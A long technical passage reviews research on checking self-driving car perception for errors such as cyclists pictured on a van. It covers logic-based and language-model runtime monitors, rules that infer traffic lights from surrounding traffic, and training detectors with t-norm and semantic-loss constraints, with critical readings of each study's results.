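The best use of a broken rule is often to trigger a check with another sensor. Suppose lidar finds a continuous flat surface for 95 in 100 depictions of cyclists and 1 in 100 real cyclists. If it finds one around the cyclist on the motorway, the probability of a real cyclist falls from 3.2 to 0.035 per cent, which is below the threshold. If it finds a body standing out from the van, the probability rises to 40 per cent, and the car has good reason to treat the object as a person who is breaking the law. Multiplying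 is more defensible here, because lidar measures the object's shape, which has little to do with the type of road. Kimbrell and colleagues suggest a related option for future systems, in which the rules can make the perception software re-evaluate part of the scene.

They also suggest giving a warning with an explanation, or proposing a different action. A warning alone wouldn't change how the car drives, but it could help engineers find pictures to add to the training data. In the van example, the obvious action is for the car to drop back by half a second. It can do that as soon as it detects the violation, before there are enough lidar points to determine whether the cyclist is flat. If the surface is flat, the program can merge the cyclist into the van's track, and the car can return to its normal following distance.

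## Monitors that question the detector: logic programs and language models

A check for errors like the pictured cyclist can run as a runtime monitor, a program separate from the detector that examines the perception software's output while the car drives. Developers can add a monitor to a car whose neural networks they can't inspect, and can correct a bad rule without retraining anything. Early monitors used hand-written logic and databases of everyday facts. Since 2023, researchers have also tried language models, which can evaluate scenes that nobody has written a rule for.

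### Reasonableness monitors

Leilani Gilpin, then at MIT, began developing "reasonableness monitors" with colleagues in 2018. A monitor takes a short description of what a perception system has detected and returns a verdict with an explanation. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, gives the example of "a wall crossing the street". A parser identifies the actor (the wall), the action (crossing), the object (the street) and any context, such as the weather. The monitor then looks up related facts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and classes the verb as one of a small set of basic actions, here moving. Its rule for moving is that the actor must be animate or have something propelling it. A wall fails this test, so the monitor returns the verdict "unreasonable" and turns the failed rule into an English sentence.

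The monitor can make exceptions based on context. A tree can't normally hit a car, but the monitor accepts a description of a tree hitting a car if there is a storm, because a storm can move a tree.

These perception rules are physical and definitional constraints. The monitors use traffic rules separately, to check the car's own plans. For example, one rule is violated if a pedestrian is in the car's path. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) takes its driving rules from the Massachusetts driving manual. The cyclists on the van would probably pass the perception rules, because "a cyclist riding along the road" is a sensible description. To question that description, a developer would have to apply traffic rules, such as the motorway ban, to other road users as well.

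Gilpin and Kagal tested the perception rules on 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable, and the monitor judged 82 per cent correctly. They also tested it on 24 driving situations, which combined four states of a traffic light, three movements of the car, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor got all 24 right, which isn't surprising with so few combinations. A hundred online workers rated how convincing 40 of the explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. Gilpin had written the descriptions for an earlier system, so these tests don't show how the monitor would handle a real detector's mistakes.

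Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, puts one monitor on the camera software, one on the lidar and one on the car's own motion, and adds a program that resolves disagreements between these subsystems. The system was tested on the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, recreated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The camera software kept changing its label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Its monitor found no connection between these labels except that they can occur in the same place, so it recommended discounting the camera. The lidar reported a large moving object. A Prolog rule classes anything large, moving and nearby as a threat, and passenger safety is the top priority, so the program followed the lidar and recommended slowing down and veering.

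A picture on a van would usually get a consistent label, so the camera's monitor would find no such inconsistency. The lidar rule would still help, because the van is large, moving and nearby regardless of what the camera detects on its doors.

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) reports a larger test on nuScenes. People have checked that dataset's labels by hand, so Gilpin had to insert errors. In each frame, about half the objects got a wrong label or a wrong size. The size errors were limited to two standard deviations to avoid absurd sizes, such as a car 20 metres wide. Over ten random runs on 18,538 objects, the monitors alone were correct on 85.6 per cent of the objects. Always trusting one arbitrarily chosen subsystem raised this to 88.9 per cent, and giving priority to threatening objects raised it to 93.5 per cent.

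In that best version, 4.8 per cent of all objects were false alarms and 1.7 per cent were errors the system missed. Only about half the objects were correctly labelled, so the system flagged nearly one correct label in ten. In a real car, most labels are right. If 1 label in 100 were wrong and the system performed equally well, only about 1 alarm in 11 would be justified.

One of the sample explanations shows a more serious problem. Gilpin had changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the system correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone. But the explanation ended with a recommendation that the car ignore objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian was.

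Random label swaps are also easier to catch than convincing pictures, because a swap often gives an object an impossible size, while a life-size picture of a cyclist is the right size for its label. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) presents the same architecture but treats its explanations mainly as a language for debugging, where a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but doesn't endanger anyone.

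### Inferring a red light from other drivers

Kimbrell and colleagues use the surrounding traffic as evidence about traffic lights and obstacles. Their system has five steps:

1. Neural networks detect objects in the camera images, draw a map of the scene from above, and classify what each nearby vehicle is doing. A clustering program then looks for groups of vehicles doing the same thing.
2. A programmer writes rules that connect group behaviour with possible causes, such as a red light or an obstacle.
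3. A Prolog program compares the groups with the reported objects and finds any rules that the scene breaks.
4. The program assumes that the group behaviour is correct, so the error must be in the reported objects.
5. It changes the reported objects to make the scene consistent.

The map covers 100 by 100 metres, with the car at the centre. The network classifies behaviour into six categories: following the lane, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, and going straight on, turning left or turning right at a junction. To find groups, the program runs DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that clusters nearby points, on the points where each type of behaviour began during the last 20 seconds. The maximum gap between neighbouring points is 2.7, presumably in metres, and two points are enough to form a group.

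In simplified form, two of the rules for a red light are:

red_light if junction_nearby ∧ group_going_straight ∧ ¬own_car_in_group

red_light if junction_nearby ∧ stopped_vehicle_in_front

Both rules assume that drivers obey the law. Drivers must stop at a red light, so the program infers a red light when drivers have stopped, or when cross traffic would otherwise be breaking the law. But a driver may also stop for a pedestrian or because the car has broken down.

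The method also assumes that the surrounding drivers obey the law. This is reasonable for a large group of vehicles, but less so when two vehicles count as a group, because one driver often follows another through a light that has just turned red. Police officers can also wave a line of cars through a red light. In either case, the system could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

The researchers recorded eight drives in four CARLA towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles. They reduced the task to a yes-or-no question of whether a red light applies to the car. The last column of the table below shows how often a program that always answered "red" would have been right. These figures aren't in the paper but follow from its published accuracy, precision and recall.

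| Recording | Detector alone | Detector with rules | Always "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 95.5% | 56% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 24% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% | 66.7% | 78% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% | 84.2% | 50% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 68% |
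| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% | 69.3% | 32% |

The 95.5 per cent accuracy for the first recording comes from an earlier paper, Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. The later paper gives 85.5 per cent, but the precision and recall it reports for that recording imply an accuracy above 92 per cent, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.

The rules improved accuracy in every recording, sometimes by a lot. But the detector alone was very weak, with accuracy below 50 per cent in five of the eight recordings, partly because the simulated weather was worse than anything in its training data. In three recordings, always answering "red" would have been more accurate than the detector and rules together, although it would be useless for driving. With a good commercial detector, the rules would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct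 answer to a wrong one.

The rules alone look more accurate because they are scored only on eligible frames, which have a junction nearby and at least one group of vehicles. The first few frames after a light turns green don't count, because a new group hasn't had time to form. On eligible frames in Town 1, Kimbrell reports 96.3 per cent accuracy with 100 vehicles and 100 per cent with 200. Over all frames in the 200-vehicle recording, the combined system was right only 83.9 per cent of the time, because the rules often had no evidence to use, as would always be the case on an empty road at night. In the later tests, the rules were usually about 95 per cent accurate on eligible frames, but their accuracy fell as low as 70 per cent.

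The obstacle test used a similar rule. If several vehicles change lane at the same place and no junction explains it, the program infers that something is blocking the lane. This can reveal an obstacle that a lorry hides from the camera. In four recordings, the detector alone found a stopped vehicle in 23 to 93 per cent of frames, and the combined system found it in every frame. But every frame contained the obstacle and every recording contained a group lane change, so the test couldn't produce a false alarm. Real drivers also change lane together to reach an exit or pass a slow lorry, which could trigger one.

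### Reasoning only when the detector is uncertain

Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that applies the rules only when the detector is uncertain. For each class, their network outputs a number, α, that represents the evidence for that class. The probability of a class is its α divided by the total α for all classes. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, is high when no class has a high probability. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training, is the number of classes divided by the total α.

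For example, evidence of 90 for "red" and 10 for "not red" gives a probability of 0.9 for red and an epistemic uncertainty of 2/100, or 0.02. Evidence of 9 and 1 gives the same probability, but the uncertainty rises to 2/10, or 0.2, because there is a tenth as much evidence.

For traffic lights, the researchers added noise and applied the rules when aleatoric uncertainty exceeded a set percentage of its average. Accuracy rose from 61–79 per cent to 83–96 per cent, even though the rules ran on far fewer frames. For obstacles, they used epistemic uncertainty to trigger the rules and tested the system with animals that the network had never seen in training. The detector alone missed every animal. The combined system found them in 29 per cent of the relevant frames in one town and 33 per cent in the other, with no false alarms. It missed the rest because the uncertainty estimate didn't always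 trigger the rules.

This saves computing time but works poorly for depictions. A large, sharp picture of a cyclist looks like the cyclists in the training data, so both kinds of uncertainty will probably be low, and the program won't apply the rules that might have exposed the mistake. A motorway check would have to run on every detected cyclist, but it takes little enough computation to do so.

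Kimbrell and colleagues didn't test depictions, but they mention a related case. If the vehicles ahead all drive past something that looks like a stop sign, it probably isn't one. This check could work for a sign on a billboard. It would work less well for the van, because in slow traffic drivers may behave much the same behind a van as behind a group of cyclists.

### Asking a language model whether a scene makes sense

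Someone has to think of billboards, murals and vans before writing rules for them. A language model's training text already covers all these things, so researchers have tried asking a model whether a scene contains anything that could confuse a self-driving car.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* tests this on familiar objects in misleading combinations, which it calls semantic anomalies. Two of its cases, a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, come from Tesla incidents. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts free-form labels turns the camera image into a list of descriptions, such as "a car on the road" and "an image of a stop sign on a billboard". The program inserts the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

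The prompt tells the model to look for anything that could make the car behave unsafely, unpredictably or illegally. It asks four questions about each object:

- Is it common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the car's behaviour?
- Can the car drive safely in its presence?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classifies the object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes worked examples in which a cyclist on the pavement is normal but a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon is an anomaly, because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

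The researchers built 69 scenarios in CARLA: 20 with ordinary stop signs or traffic lights, 16 with stop signs on billboards or posters, 18 with traffic lights on trucks, and 15 with strange objects such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. The monitor flagged 94 per cent of the stop signs on billboards or posters, 84 per cent of the traffic lights on trucks and all of the strange objects. It also raised false alarms in 22 per cent of the observations with no anomaly in view, and in 46 per cent of those from the ordinary traffic-light scenarios. At two observations a second, the 22 per cent rate means a false alarm every 2.3 seconds or so on average.

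The scoring favours the monitor because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but counted false alarms separately for each observation. If an anomaly is in view for five seconds, a monitor that raises alarms at random 22 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of catching it. Frequent alarms don't fully explain the language model's result, though, because a method based on visual novelty had nearly the same overall false alarm rate and caught only 48 per cent of the anomalies.

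Many of the errors came from the object detector's descriptions. In one case, the detector described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, although there was no billboard in the scene. A car that relied on this description might drive through a junction without stopping. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with perfect ones, the monitor caught every anomaly and false alarms fell to 8 per cent.

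Other errors came from the language model. It once classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because a self-driving car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". In that case and one other, changing the order of the listed objects reversed the classification.

The monitor was also bad at finding ordinary detector errors. In the normal scenarios, it raised an alarm for 9 per cent of the scenes with a detection error and 42 per cent of those without one. A method that estimates the detector's uncertainty caught 80 per cent at a similar false alarm rate. The language model can't see the image, so it has no basis for flagging a wrong label that sounds plausible. For example, it probably won't flag "a cyclist behind a van". It can help in this case only if another detector has already recognised that the cyclist is a picture.

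### Giving the model the image

A vision-language model receives the image itself. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o images from the same kinds of CARLA scenes and asked it much the same four questions. They scored every frame separately, which is stricter. GPT-4o caught 12 per cent of the frames with a picture of a stop sign, 30 per cent of those with traffic lights on a truck and 62 per cent of those with a strange object. False alarms were rare, at 3 per cent overall.

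Some of GPT-4o's explanations show odd reasoning. It identified one stop sign as part of a billboard but classified it as normal, calling it "an important safety reminder". That description is reasonable for a billboard but doesn't address the danger that a car might stop for the sign. In another scene, GPT-4o correctly reported an anomaly but attributed it to a truck's position instead of the traffic lights the truck was carrying. The simulator's artificial images may also have made the task harder.

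Ronecker and colleagues compared this with a method that uses no language. The vision model DINOv2 converts each of 256 image patches into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content. The program compares these embeddings with a database from normal drives and flags any that differ too much. A second version first separates the image into objects and averages the embeddings within each one. With small patches filtered out, this version caught 44 per cent of the anomalous frames, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o, but had a false alarm rate of 17 per cent. It caught 17 per cent of the frames with a pictured stop sign.

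This method mainly detects novelty. When a Tesla Cybertruck carried the traffic lights, the patch-based version sometimes flagged only the truck, because there were no Cybertrucks in the normal recordings. Vans and cyclists are both common, so a picture of cyclists on a van might not look new. The method can locate an anomaly in the image, but it can't identify what is wrong with it.

### Newer tests

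Two studies from 2026 illustrate how hard it is for a monitor to be both fast and accurate. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, proposes a vision-language model that checks the road once or twice a second and hands control to a backup system if it finds an anomaly. The model is meant to check, among other things, that road signs stay still and that other road users' behaviour is compatible with traffic rules. The researchers used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a fairly small Nvidia model for robotics. They compressed it and sped up its calculations, which cut the time per answer from about 25 seconds to half a second on a single graphics card.

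Part of the saving came from limiting the answer to one word, "Normal" or "Anomaly", so the model gives no explanation. When compressed to one four-bit format, the model performed competitively on still images but caught only 10.6 per cent of the anomalies in video. The still-image tests used pictures of damaged roads rather than road users, so they provide little evidence about the van.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) does include depictions, such as stop signs on billboards and clothing, brake lights on a video screen, and murals. Its monitor judges the car's response to the scene. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, is given a short video that ends before the car's decisive action and predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did,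 so stopping for a pictured stop sign counts as an anomaly, while continuing past it is normal. The comparison treats "continue" and "slow down" as compatible, so the monitor doesn't flag a car that brakes gently for a picture.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent when the same model watched the whole clip and gave a verdict directly. The monitor caught 77 per cent of the anomalies, compared with 54 per cent for the direct method, but its false alarm rate was 12 per cent rather than 7. In a variant where people marked the moment of decision, it caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions to harmless things but, worryingly, only 19 of 40 failures to react to real hazards.

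Half of that variant's 42 errors came from one group of scenes with a mural. It got 10 of these 31 scenes right, while the direct method got 19. A monitor can therefore handle billboards well and still fail on another kind of picture.

The prompt included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from depictions, which raised the direct method's accuracy from 62.1 to 74.5 per cent. But the researchers chose the instruction from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same clips, so the benefit may be smaller on new scenes. They also trained the model on some of the scenes. It was then 93.6 per cent accurate on new versions of familiar scenarios, but at most 73.6 per cent accurate on scenarios it hadn't seen.

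### Coverage, speed and explanations

Logic programs cover only the situations somebody has written rules for. Kimbrell and colleagues handle two, and both need other traffic nearby. Language models can respond to almost any scene, but the mural and stop-sign results show that their responses can be wrong. GPT-4o and text-davinci-003 are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

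Speed is the main obstacle to using language models on the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in the half-second that the compressed Nvidia model needs. The monitor by Adejumo and colleagues took a median of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, during which the car would travel 1.3 kilometres. Much of that time goes into written reasoning, without which the direct method's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 62.1 per cent. This monitor is better suited to searching recorded drives for mistakes. Neither Gilpin nor Kimbrell and colleagues report how long their rules take to run, but a simple rule such as the motorway ban should take far less time than detecting the cyclist.

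A Prolog program always gives the same answer for the same facts, which makes it easier to test and certify. But the facts still come from neural networks, so a small change in the image can change the result. Language models can also vary between runs. When Adejumo and colleagues ran their monitor on 80 clips with three different random seeds, it got 68, 68 and 64 right.

Both kinds of monitor can produce explanations in English. A logic program's explanation lists the rules and facts that produced the verdict, so an engineer can trace an error to a faulty rule or fact, but it may be less informative than a language model's. In one billboard clip, Qwen3.8's explanation was that a real stop sign "would never be mounted on a billboard gantry" over a fast-moving highway. That is a good rule about where signs belong, and nobody had to write it. But a language model can also give a correct verdict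 for the wrong reason, as GPT-4o's comment on the badly positioned truck shows.

Such explanations also need checking. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's stated reasoning with the path it plans. This task differs from catching a wrong label, but it allows a direct comparison between language models and fixed rules. When given the path's position relative to the lane, all four language models did better than a rule-based monitor. A model with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.71 with lane positions. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82 with lane positions and 0.61 with only raw coordinates.

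The choice of measurements can therefore matter more than the size of the model. In the van example, a developer could use the motorway ban to decide when to query a language model, then give it the part of the image around the cyclist, the measured distances to the cyclist and the van, and the type of road. The car would already have dropped back by the time the answer arrived.

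## Training networks to respect the rules

A monitor can correct a wrong label while the car drives, but the detector will make the same mistake the next time the van appears. A developer can use the rules to train the detector so that it makes fewer such mistakes. Training this way adds no computing time on the road but, unlike a monitor, requires access to the detector's network and retraining whenever a rule changes.

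### Turning a rule into a number

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the annotators' labels. To include a rule, a developer adds a penalty to the loss that grows gradually as the scores come closer to breaking the rule. Ordinary logic can't provide such a penalty, because its statements are either true or false.

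Take the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at the same time, and suppose the network scores one light 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. A t-norm is a way of calculating "and" for values between 0 and 1. It gives the same answers as ordinary logic when both values are 0 or 1, and raising either value never lowers the result. "Not a" is simply 1 − a. The three most common t-norms give different values for "red and green":

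| T-norm | Formula for "a and b" | "Red and green" | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | lowers only the green score |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.4 | lowers both scores equally |
| Product | ab | 0.48 | lowers both, green faster |

The rule forbids a light from being both red and green, so the value of that combination is the penalty. The Łukasiewicz penalty is zero when the two scores add up to 1 or less, so it has no effect on a light with 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green. The product of the two scores still gives that light a penalty of 0.09.

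Longer rules work the same way. Suppose anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. An object breaks this rule if it is crossing, isn't a pedestrian and isn't a cyclist. With scores of 0.9 for crossing, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.2 for cyclist, the product penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.504. Training can reduce it by raising the pedestrian or cyclist score or by lowering the crossing score. The rule doesn't show which score is wrong, so the network still needs labelled examples.

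The semantic loss, an alternative to t-norms, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations a rule permits. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) works through it for a traffic light. With the scores above, the permitted combinations are red only (0.32), green only (0.12) and neither (0.08). They total 0.52, so the loss is −ln 0.52, or 0.65. Here, 0.52 is 1 minus the product penalty, but the two methods can differ on other rules. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) note in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* that t-norm penalties can depend on how a developer writes the rule. For example, "red and red" means the same as "red", but the product gives the first a value of 0.64 and the second 0.8. The semantic loss depends only on which combinations the rule permits.

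### Nine predictions in ten break a rule

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of this approach on driving footage. It uses 22 dashcam videos of about eight minutes each, in which annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light. Each box has labels from a list of 41, covering what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 constraints on which labels can go together. 214 of them rule out a pair of labels, such as red and green, and most of the others link actions to the objects that can perform them. Together, the constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

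The researchers trained six video-recognition models on this footage without the constraints. About nine in ten predictions broke at least one constraint, whatever threshold the researchers used for accepting a label. More accurate models didn't necessarily break fewer constraints.

Many of these violations were probably missing labels rather than absurd combinations, which makes the result less alarming. A box with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, because every box must contain some object and every object except a traffic light must have a location. The average prediction also broke about two. The share of predictions that broke a constraint was lowest at a threshold of 0.1 and reached 99 per cent at 0.9, where fewer labels are accepted.

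But all six models also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows one model labelling a light as red in one frame and as both red and green in the next.

### Training with the constraints and correcting the output

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues then used the constraints in two ways. During training, they multiplied the t-norm penalties for all 243 by a weight of 1, 10 or 100 and added them to the loss. They also corrected each prediction after the network made it, using a solver that minimizes the changes needed to satisfy every constraint. The correction took at most about a millisecond.

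If every change to a label carries the same penalty, removing "red" from the impossible traffic light is as good as removing "green", even though the network was more confident of red. Making as few changes as possible reduced accuracy for all six models. The researchers got better results when they set a higher penalty for changing a label that the model usually gets right, or one with a confident score. If the model is equally reliable on both colours, this method removes "green".

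The table shows the results for the model that did best overall. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the labelled objects and adds fewer false ones. The predicted box must overlap the annotated one by at least 50 per cent in the looser test and 75 per cent in the stricter one.

| Use of the constraints | Looser test | Stricter test | Guaranteed to satisfy them |
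|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | 15.98 | No |
| In training | 31.78 | 17.26 | No |
| In correcting the output | 30.78 | 16.03 | Yes |
| Both | 31.81 | 17.27 | Yes |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from training, but training never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a constraint. Correcting the output removed every violation but hardly changed the accuracy. A model can therefore satisfy all 243 constraints and still make most of the same mistakes.

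One reason for the small gains is that the annotators' labels already satisfy the constraints. If an annotator has marked a light as red and not green, the ordinary loss lowers the green score without help from the constraints. The constraints should help more when there are fewer labels, and Stoian and colleagues found that they did. With a fifth of the labelled data, the best t-norm raised the score from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the data, the best t-norm raised the score from 33.39 to 34.42, and the Gödel t-norm lowered it by 1.23. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the evaluation videos to pick each model's best result during training.

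Stoian and colleagues also applied the penalties to unlabelled video, which is much cheaper to collect. Using a tenth of the labelled data and the same amount of unlabelled video, they raised the score from 24.49 to 27.24. This worked only if they trained on the labelled data alone first.

Memory was another obstacle. A detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, and the usual method stores a number for every combination of box, constraint and label. The researchers estimated this would take over 100 gigabytes for a realistic driving model. Most constraints involve only two labels, so they processed one label at a time and skipped the constraints that didn't mention it. All 243 constraints then fitted on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, where the usual method could handle only 40.

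### Why the constraints leave out traffic law

None of the 243 constraints would catch the cyclists pictured on the van, because each constraint applies to a single box. One forbids labelling the same box as both a cyclist and a medium-sized vehicle, the category that includes vans, but a pictured cyclist has a separate box inside the van's. A box labelled "cyclist", "moving away" and "in the car's lane" satisfies every constraint.

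Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always obey them. They kept only constraints that every annotated box in the dataset satisfied. They also wanted to use simple logic, which would need extra operators to express what should happen rather than what is the case.

Suppose a developer added the ban on cycling on motorways to the loss. For an object on a known motorway, the product penalty is the cyclist score s multiplied by the rule's weight. If an annotator has marked a real cyclist there, the ordinary loss is commonly −ln s, which is lowest when s is 1. With a rule weight of 10, the total loss is −ln s + 10s, which is lowest when s is 0.1. Training would then teach the network to give real cyclists on motorways a score of 0.1, even if it could recognise them perfectly.

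With a weight below 1, the total is again lowest at s = 1, so the rule no longer outweighs the annotator's label. But unlabelled video has no such label to counteract the rule, so any weight lowers the score of a real rider. A behavioural rule would therefore be most dangerous in the setting where Stoian and colleagues found constraints most useful.

Checking rules against a dataset isn't enough to make them safe either, because a rule that holds throughout three hours of video may still be broken every day. One of the 243 constraints is that a cyclist can't brake. This was true of the annotations but is false of real cyclists, because the label "brake" covers slowing down as well as lit brake lights. If a network correctly reports a braking cyclist, the correction step has to remove "brake" or "cyclist".

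### Learning how much weight a rule deserves

A developer can also use data to set how much each rule counts. Adilova, Schulz and colleagues did this in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (2021), using Probabilistic Soft Logic, a framework in which facts have truth values from 0 to 1 and rules have weights. Their system combines the rules with the network's scores after the network has run, so the network doesn't change.

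One rule makes an object more likely to be a pedestrian if it is on a pavement and close to a traffic signal. Suppose "on a pavement" has a value of 0.9, "close to the other object" 0.8, and "the other object is a traffic signal" 1. The Łukasiewicz t-norm combines these into 0.7. If the object's current value for "pedestrian" is 0.4, it falls 0.3 short of satisfying the rule. The program squares this shortfall and multiplies the result by the rule's weight to get a penalty. It then looks for the values that minimize the total penalty over all rules and objects.

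The program learned the weights from annotated images. Some rules that had seemed sensible got weights of around 0.00001, which in effect removed them. One was that an object near a traffic sign is more likely to be a pedestrian. Learning the weights helps guard against bad intuitions, but cyclists on motorways are probably too rare for the program to learn a weight for the rule that bans them.

The researchers tested how well the system identified pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals in images with artificial brightness, fog, frost or snow added at five levels of severity. As the distortion increased, the network's scores fell sharply, while the scores from the rules barely changed. Combining the two gave better results than the network alone.

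However, the program got each object's outline from the human annotations, which the artificial fog and snow didn't affect. On a real foggy road, it would first have to find the objects. The researchers also chose a small, weak network to make the benefit of the rules easier to see. The experiment shows that context can help a network correctly label an object that is hard to recognise, but not how often it would do so in a car.

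The facts the program uses include what lies under an object and what lies behind it. These would work well for the van, because a real cyclist has road under the wheels, while a pictured one has more of the van there. Adilova and colleagues didn't include a class for depictions, but a developer could add one and learn the weight of a rule like this from examples.

### Traffic signs under attack

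Traffic signs are easier to describe with firm rules because the law fixes their shapes and colours. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this to make a sign classifier more resistant to stickers and other alterations. They used inductive logic programming, which finds rules that fit the positive examples and exclude the negative ones, to learn one rule for each of eleven signs. For example, the rule for a no-passing sign is that it is red and round.

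The network predicts a sign's type, shape and colour separately. Suppose it gives 0.8 for "no passing", 0.7 for "round" and 0.9 for "red". The product t-norm multiplies these values, so the predictions satisfy the rule that a "no passing" sign is round and red to a degree of about 0.5. The Gödel t-norm takes the lowest value, which gives 0.7. The program calculates the degree for all eleven rules and subtracts the highest from 1 to get the penalty.

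The researchers trained each version ten times on 1,650 images and averaged the results. On ordinary stop signs, the Gödel version was only slightly more accurate than the same network without the rules. On five sets of attacked stop signs, it was much more accurate, and the product version's accuracy fell between theirs. A likely reason is that the rules encourage the network to link a sign's type to its shape, which a few stickers don't change.

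This wouldn't help with a faithful picture of a sign. The penalty is low whenever the type, shape and colour match one of the eleven rules, and the stop sign on Jason Carr's T-shirt matches one perfectly.

Good results on a few kinds of attack don't guarantee good results on others. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses part of the ROAD-R data to examine whether any sufficiently small change to an image could make a network break a constraint it had satisfied. Manas and colleagues explain that the method tracks the range of values each calculation could produce, through both the network and the rules. An exact answer would take too long to compute, so the method gives a conservative approximation. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only small changes to the image and wouldn't show that the network's original label was right.

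### Newer methods and rules written by language models

In the perception research that Manas and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, the rules still mostly concern which labels are compatible. Research on prediction and planning makes more use of traffic law, but most studies cover only a few rules, such as those for motorways or basic signals.

One newer method in their review keeps several possible labels when the evidence is unclear. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. It then uses a database of relations between objects, actions and places to remove labels that don't fit together. This made the sets up to 80 per cent smaller while keeping the guaranteed probability. For the van, a set containing both "cyclist" and "van" would be safer than a confident choice of either. However, the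 guarantee holds only on average over scenes like those used to set it up, so it doesn't ensure the same probability for a particular kind of rare scene.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to write constraints. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, described 18 tasks in ordinary English, listed the variables, and had models write the logical formulas. They then compared networks trained with these formulas to networks trained with versions written by experts.

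Their main method adds a final layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero and scales up the others. For the traffic light with 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, the probabilities of the permitted combinations add up to 0.52. Dividing each by that total gives 62 per cent for red only, 23 per cent for green only and 15 per cent for neither. If the formula mistakenly forbids a combination that can occur, the network can never output it, however clear the image is.

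The best model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks. For a task in which a car must decide whether to go forward, stop or turn, its formula matched the experts' exactly. For ROAD-R, its formula permitted 1.03 times as many combinations as the experts' formula, but it allowed some that the experts had forbidden and forbade some that they had allowed. The trained network's F1 score fell from 0.31 to about 0.22. The other two models in this comparison produced no usable formula for ROAD-R.

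Part of the difficulty may be that the experts' constraints reflect how annotators used the labels. Good knowledge of cycling would not lead a language model to produce a rule that forbids cyclists from braking. The researchers tested only models with public weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

Formulas that were too permissive usually did little harm, because the network could learn from the data which combinations were unlikely. On a different task, a formula that was too strict permitted only 2 per cent of the valid combinations and lowered F1 by 0.11. This is a good reason to leave doubtful traffic rules out of such a layer.

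### Driving systems trained end to end

All these methods need labels, which an end-to-end system may not produce. In such a system, a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or a driving command, and developers train it on how well it drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that the network can develop whatever internal representation suits the whole task.

End-to-end driving systems don't reliably learn traffic law from examples. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two of them in simulation and found significant red-light violations even in clear, sunny weather. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that research on such systems has concentrated on vehicles and pedestrians and largely ignored traffic lights and signs, which may partly explain the problem. Adding explicit information about lights and signs improved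 driving in every type of system it tested.

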